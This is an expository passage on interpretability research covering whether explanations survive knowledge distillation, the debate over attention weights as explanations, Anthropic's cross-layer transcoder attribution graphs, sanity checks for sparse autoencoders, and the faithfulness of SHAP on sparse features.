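Smaller networks do not seem to have worse heatmaps than larger ones. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using five explanation methods and three datasets in which experts had outlined the relevant region. In most comparisons, the smaller network's heatmaps matched the outlines at least as well as the larger network's. But none of the networks was distilled from a larger one, and the scores measure how well the heatmaps match the outlines, not how well they reflect the network's computation.

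*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internal workings of a student network with those of its teacher. The teacher was GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million parameters. In both models, each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a small network that processes each position separately. The task was to continue a number sequence mixed with other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2".

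To find out which parts matter, they replaced a part's activations with its average activations on prompts with scrambled sequences. They then measured the drop in the model's logit for the correct next number minus its logit for the last number in the prompt. They kept the parts whose replacement lowered this difference by at least 20%. The remaining set of parts, called a circuit, was much smaller in the student. Removing the main attention heads had these effects:

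| What the head does | Drop in the teacher | Drop in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33.18% | 87.73% |
| Carries them to the end of the prompt | 41.64% | 72.83% |
| Finds the next number | 34.94% | 77.57% |

Without its head for detecting numbers, the teacher still has a logit difference of about 4.1, which makes the correct number about 59 times as likely as the wrong one. The student's difference falls to about 0.46, so the correct number is only 1.6 times as likely.

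The student is simpler to describe in some ways. One of its layers appears to do what two layers do in the teacher, and the student lacks a part that pushed the teacher towards the wrong answer. Its head for finding the next number is also more specialised. It promotes the last number as well as the next one on only 4% of prompts, compared with 59% for the teacher's head.

The student's circuit is also easier to find by removing one part at a time. When two heads can do the same job, removing either one changes little, so the test may miss both, as in the "or" model. This problem doesn't arise in a student without spare heads.

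That advantage comes from the student's lack of backups, which also makes it more fragile. But nobody removes attention heads from a model in normal use, so the large drops do not on their own show that the student will fail on unusual text. Haskins and Adams suspect that it may, and point to other work on distilled models. In Abbasi's results, the large teacher's advantage in recognising unfamiliar services shrank over 35 weeks of changing internet traffic, which suggests that small students are not fragile in every respect.

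Size alone explains part of the difference. A student with half as many layers has half as many heads, so if the work were shared equally, each part would do twice as much. But the average drop from removing one part was four times as large in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2. It was about 2.7 times as large in a student of BERT and 2.6 times as large in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama, a much larger language model.

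DistilGPT2 was also worse at the task to begin with, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama student depended more on single parts than its teacher did, despite doing slightly better at the task. Students did not always depend more on single parts, though. Removing the last of the small networks that process each position reduced BERT's logit difference by 77% and its student's by only 5%.

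Haskins and Adams did not train the same small networks without a teacher, so they cannot separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. Han and colleagues included that control but did not measure the teacher.

### Heatmaps that improve and worsen

Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, measured how much of a heatmap falls on the labelled object before and after distillation. They distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 with five combinations of temperature and α. Distillation raised the share of the Grad-CAM map on the object from 9.2% to 9.5% when α was 0.1, but lowered it to 7.7% when α was 0.9. Changing the temperature from 4 to 10 had little effect. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of concept detectors rose with temperature when α was 0.5, and was higher with a teacher than without one even when α was 0.9.

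The result is uncertain because the undistilled ResNet-34 scored 9.2% in this comparison but 6.3% in a separate comparison of different kinds of networks. The ResNet-34 student of ResNet-152 scored about the same in both, with 8.2% in the first (at a temperature of 4 and an α of 0.5) and 8.3% in the second. Distillation therefore seems to worsen the maps by a tenth in the first comparison and to improve them by a third in the second.

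Czufarow and Babin conclude that students keep the teacher's broad focus but lose fine detail, because a smaller share of the Guided Grad-CAM map lay on the object in all five settings. Guided Grad-CAM fails the test with randomised weights, so a change in its maps is weak evidence about what the student learned. Their other results also do not fit the conclusion well. Fine detail improved by up to a third in EfficientNet students, which are convolutional, and fell by more than half in a transformer distilled from another transformer. All the students started from weights already trained on ImageNet and trained for only 15 more rounds, so the study tests a late adjustment more than learning from a teacher.

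### Whether a student's explanation holds for its teacher

Even a perfect explanation of a student may not explain its teacher. Suppose the teacher computes *x* + sin(100*x*)/50, the wavy function from the discussion of unstable explanations, and the student computes *x*. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.02, but their slopes differ by up to 2, because the student's is always 1 while the teacher's ranges from −1 to 3. Like a smoothed map, the student's slope describes how the teacher responds to large changes in *x* but not to tiny ones.

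With more features, it matters which explanation one transfers. Let the student compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the teacher *x*₁ + *x*₂ + sin(100(*x*₁ − *x*₂))/50. Again the outputs differ by at most 0.02. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, the two features receive:

| Explanation | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
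| Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 0.99 and 1.01 |

Integrated Gradients fails to transfer because *x*₁ and *x*₂ stay equal along the straight line, where the teacher's slopes are always 3 and −1. Shapley values depend only on differences between a model's outputs, so if two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every input the calculation uses, their Shapley values differ by at most 2ε. The same bound holds for the effect of removing a feature. But these calculations use altered and sometimes impossible inputs, while developers usually measure a student's fidelity on ordinary test data.

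In practice, student networks often don't match their teachers closely, even on ordinary data. Stanton and colleagues showed in 2021 that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without matching its outputs. As Haskins and Adams recount, this happened even when the student was large enough to copy the teacher, because the training problem was hard to solve.

*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) compares a ResNet-34 teacher with a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet. The student predicted the same class as the teacher for 81.2% of images. A ResNet-18 trained without the teacher agreed with it on 76.8%, so distillation raised agreement by only 4.4 percentage points. For nearly a fifth of the images, an explanation of the student's prediction would concern a different class from the one the teacher predicted.

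Students do take on some of their teacher's characteristics. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite work by Ojha and colleagues in which students' Grad-CAM maps resembled their teacher's more closely than a separately trained network's maps did. Abbasi ran a stricter test by distilling the same small network from two equally accurate teachers, one a group of five networks and the other a single wide network. At a temperature of 4, each student's ranking of connections by how unfamiliar they seemed moved slightly towards its own teacher's. At a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy, neither student's ranking moved towards its teacher's.

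Reliance on shortcuts seems to depend more on size than on the teacher. Abbasi added an artificial hint about the correct service to the training data. The hint was always right in one version, and in the others it was right in a fixed share of examples and random in the rest. The table shows how much a network's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when the hint was wrong instead of right:

| Share of examples with a correct hint guaranteed | Teacher | Small network, labels only | Distilled student |
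|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

At 90%, the distilled student depended on the hint almost twice as much as the teacher did, but so did the small network trained without a teacher. An auditor who explained the student would find a real shortcut but overestimate how much the teacher relied on it. The students that became over-confident had no access to the hint, so an auditor who explained them could not have discovered that their teachers relied on it.

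A student can also acquire a shortcut that its teacher avoids. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used training photos in which every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. The teacher had received extra training to focus on the bird. Because bird and background always matched, a student could reproduce the teacher's outputs using either one. When the backgrounds were swapped, four kinds of distilled student were right only 21% to 28% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the students were mostly following the background.

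### Matching explanations during training

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues try to prevent this by adding the teacher's explanation to the loss. Their method, e2KD, minimises

loss = distillation loss + λ · (1 − similarity of the two explanations)

where the similarity is the cosine similarity between the teacher's and the student's Grad-CAM maps for the class that the teacher predicts. On the swapped backgrounds, accuracy rose to between 32% and 38%, and agreement with the teacher rose from 56–59% to 64–69%. The students still followed the background more often than the bird, but less than before. This is better evidence than a closer match between heatmaps, which the loss rewards directly.

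The method helps most when training data is scarce. With 50 ImageNet photos per class, agreement with the teacher rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, it rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. Even then, students that learn to produce maps similar to their teacher's can differ from it on about 18% of predictions.

An earlier method, XDistillation, gives the student an approximation of the teacher's explanation as an extra input. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) trained a separate network to predict the teacher's SHAP map from the image, then fed that network's output into the student alongside the student's own features. The average squared distance between the student's and the teacher's SHAP maps was 0.026, compared with 0.027 for ordinary distillation. Accuracy on small photos rose from 90.2% to 90.9%, but the new student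 also had about a quarter more parameters. Both gains are small, and a student that receives an approximation of the teacher's explanation may still reach its answer in a different way from the teacher.

Other methods match the networks' internal activations. SubDistill, which Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, developed for students that need only a few of the teacher's classes, minimises this quantity at each chosen layer:

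average of ‖*V*(*a*ₛ − mean of *a*ₛ) − *U*ᵀ(*a*ₜ − mean of *a*ₜ)‖²

Here *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's activations. The matrix *U* selects directions in the teacher's layer along which activations vary strongly and which affect the gap between the teacher's two highest output scores. *V* can rotate or reflect the student's activations but not stretch them, since a more flexible *V* could make up for what the student had failed to learn.

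Chormai and colleagues report that students trained this way are more accurate than students trained with other layer-by-layer methods and produce heatmaps closer to the teacher's. Matching activations constrains how the student computes its answer more directly than matching heatmaps does. But the student is matched to the teacher only along the directions in *U*, so an explanation of the student can miss anything the teacher computes outside them, including a shortcut that affects only the classes left out.

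## Sparse replacement models for language models

Matching a network's internal activations can also help explain it, provided that the replacement parts are easier to interpret than the originals. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied this idea to language models by replacing parts of a model with wider networks in which only a few units are active at a time. They used these replacements to trace how the model arrives at its next word. Many researchers had earlier tried the simpler method of using a model's attention weights, which it calculates anyway, to identify the words that mattered.

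### The dispute over attention weights

The dispute over this practice in 2019 mostly concerned networks that classify texts. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ for each word, its hidden state. An attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ and combines the hidden states:

summary = Σₜ αₜ *h*ₜ, where the weights are positive and add up to 1

The prediction depends only on this summary. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the attention weights explained the prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

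Neither was generally true. The weights had an average rank correlation with gradients of 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling them changed the output by a median of 0.006, and weights that highlighted "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words decide those cases.

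This is possible because each hidden state can carry information about the whole text. Suppose the states at "waste" and "was" both indicate a bad review, and either one alone would give a logit of −4.6. The predicted probability of a positive review is then 1%, no matter how the network divides the weight between them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest, so the weights cannot be set arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

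They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a dataset can't settle the dispute. On four others, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention weights

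This largely worked. On film reviews, the second network scored 0.905 and the first 0.902, although their weights differed by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. To compare the usefulness of the two sets of weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
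|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore identify words that are informative about the label. But this doesn't show that the original network's predictions depended on those words, which is what faithfulness requires. The second network is also weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because it is a different model. Each network's weights could be faithful to that network, as with the equally accurate credit models whose explanations differed. Jain and Wallace's experiments stay within one model and show that its attention weights give little information without the hidden states.

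Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights are explanations depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. The finding may also be limited to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

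### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Today's language models are transformers. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads and small networks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each position, add their results to this stream. The units of an MLP are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to a common hypothesis, called superposition, the model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them.

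In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders to stand in for a language model's MLPs. A transcoder receives the input of one MLP layer and learns to reproduce its output, but it has far more units, called features, and a training penalty keeps almost all of them at zero for any given token. A researcher can look up which texts activate the few active features and which words they make the model more likely to output. The better-known sparse autoencoder is built similarly but reproduces its own input, so it describes what the model represents at one point rather than what a layer does.

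In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) · *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σₖ *D*(*k*→ℓ) · *a*(*k*), with *k* running from 1 to ℓ

Here *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a*(ℓ) lists the activations of the features there, and *ŷ*(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the MLP's true output *y*(ℓ). *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

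Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*D*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

where *D*ᵢ contains all the output weights of feature *i*. The second term is the penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7%.

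Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces the "replacement model". Its most likely token matched the 18-layer model's in 50% of cases, tested on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The test left out the easiest tokens, but a surrogate that disagrees with the original model on half of the tested tokens can't explain that model on its own. Errors in early layers also carry over into later ones.

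### An exact match on one prompt

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each reconstruction and the MLP's true output, and add it back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention pattern (how much each position takes from every other) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

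The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. The error terms would produce it with any features, even random ones.

What the local model offers is simple arithmetic. With attention and denominators fixed, the contribution of feature *s* to the input of a later feature *t* is

contribution = *a*ₛ · *w*ₛₜ

where *w*ₛₜ is a fixed weight for the prompt. These contributions add up to the total input of *t* before its threshold, just as weights times values add up to the loan score. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even short prompts can have millions of connections, so a program removes nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

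The error terms show how much of the original model's computation the replacement model fails to capture. In a graph for one fairly typical prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error terms. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, that share was 37%.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths use the rough sizes of the two numbers to promote sums around 92, and all the paths together favour 95.

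The model needs the intermediate feature for the pair because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly. A single feature's input is one amount for the first number plus one for the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If both of the first two inputs exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must as well. A feature that responded to every way of making 5 would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

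The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues ran the original model and set a group of features to the negative of its usual activation. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 shut down the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The experiments support the separation into two paths well, but not the exact account of the digits, and asking Claude how it did the sum would not have tested either claim.

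The case also shows how easily people mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, based on examples in ordinary text, that the feature for 6 and 9 responded to sums ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could plot the feature's activity for all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of inputs for a feature that seems to be about harmful requests.

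### How well interventions confirm the graphs

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions results from the experimental design. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention pattern during the experiments, as they do when building the graph, so a feature's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph. Effects further along the path are a better test. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

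They also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This is good agreement, but it covers only the size of the effects, not their direction. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over more layers, especially in size. A claim that one feature activates another soon afterwards is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain. Other researchers can use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, to build such graphs for models with trained transcoders and run their own interventions.

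### Where the method fails

Ameisen and colleagues list a number of failures, and frozen attention causes some of the worst. The method takes attention weights as given, so its graphs can miss the most interesting step. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to it because the preceding word was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

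Error terms can also obscure nearly all of the model's computation. When a user requested password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs show only active features, but it can also matter that a feature is inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To find such features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

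Features may also be too specific. On twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no feature was active every time, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Even after pruning, the graphs take a long time to read. The connections that hold across all prompts are even harder to interpret, because many large weights link features that are never active together.

Finally, the transcoder may produce the right output through different steps from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the version with one transcoder per layer has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over many layers. The cross-layer version collapses the repeated Copenhagen steps, so its graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

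The training loss favors such shortcuts. Suppose a feature writes to two layers with weights of length 1 each. The combined length is √2, so for small activations its penalty is proportional to about 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate features with the same activation. No term in the loss rewards preserving the intermediate steps.

### Random networks and random features

The randomisation test for heatmaps has a counterpart for sparse features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with the usual automated method, in which a language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to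 judge whether tokens marked in other texts activate the feature.

In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, particularly for the larger models. In a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that random models score well because they still turn the same token into a similar pattern each time. An autoencoder can then find features for individual words, which are easy to describe.

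In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they kept responding to one or a few. So the autoencoders' features reflected the effects of training, but the score did not. A faithful description of a random network may well be simple and easy to read. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract a feature is.

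Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Each feature has two sets of weights. One determines when it is active, and the other is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They froze one set at random values in two of their baselines, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. On activations from the language model Gemma 2, they report:

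| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These measures clearly can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the baselines learned more than the word "random" suggests. In the first two, the other set of weights was still trained. In the third, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A feature could meet this condition by combining 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times a useful direction at right angles to it, which would give it a similarity of 0.6 with the useful direction. By comparison, two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions usually have a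 similarity close to zero.

Their experiment with known features is more damaging. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones.

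The fourth type, TopK, allows only a fixed number of active features per input. It recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. A better design can help a lot, at least when the number of features and the number active are known in advance. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that another design, Matryoshka, would help with overly specific features by keeping broad and narrow ones side by side. In this experiment, it recovered a few more features of medium frequency but lost some of the most common ones.

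### More than one way to describe the same activations

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features, and several descriptions can fit the model equally well. Suppose a model represents French text and questions as two perpendicular directions, and a French question has an activation of 1 along each. An autoencoder can reproduce this exactly with two separate features, or with a single feature for French questions that points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 2 for the separate features and 1.41 for the combined one. The penalty therefore favors the combined feature when the autoencoder has spare capacity, even if the model treats language and questions separately.

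Both descriptions reproduce the activation perfectly, so measuring the error more precisely won't decide between them, but an intervention might. If the model still asks a question, but in English, after the direction for French is suppressed, that favours the separate features. Citing Méloux and colleagues (2025), Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods generally explain a model that was never trained to make the explanation valid. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because its concepts are a step in its own computation.

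### SHAP on sparse features

Once a model's activations have been divided into features, attribution methods can rank the features as they would rank inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, or probes, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. Then they raised 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these changes:

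| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP partly indicated how much a feature mattered, but not whether it pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant, and none remained so in a check with ten smaller samples of features. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another considerably better for the neural probe (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods was again poor evidence of faithfulness.

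Averaging partly explains the result for direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and means of 0.51 and 0.50 gets +0.02, but it would get −0.02 if the reference sentences happened to have a mean of 0.52. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction fairly well. SHAP values for individual sentences also predicted it better than the averages did, though their correlations with the direction were only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

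The probes are another source of disagreement, because SHAP explained how the probes used the features, while the interventions measured how GPT-2 used them. A probe can rely on a feature that correlates with positive reviews even if GPT-2 does not use that feature to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature affected by the edit above a random other feature 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler reason may also be that a feature switched off by the deletion gets an attribution of minus its weight times its average activation. This is close to zero for a rarely active feature, which makes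 it hard to distinguish from the thousands of unrelated features whose attributions are also close to zero.
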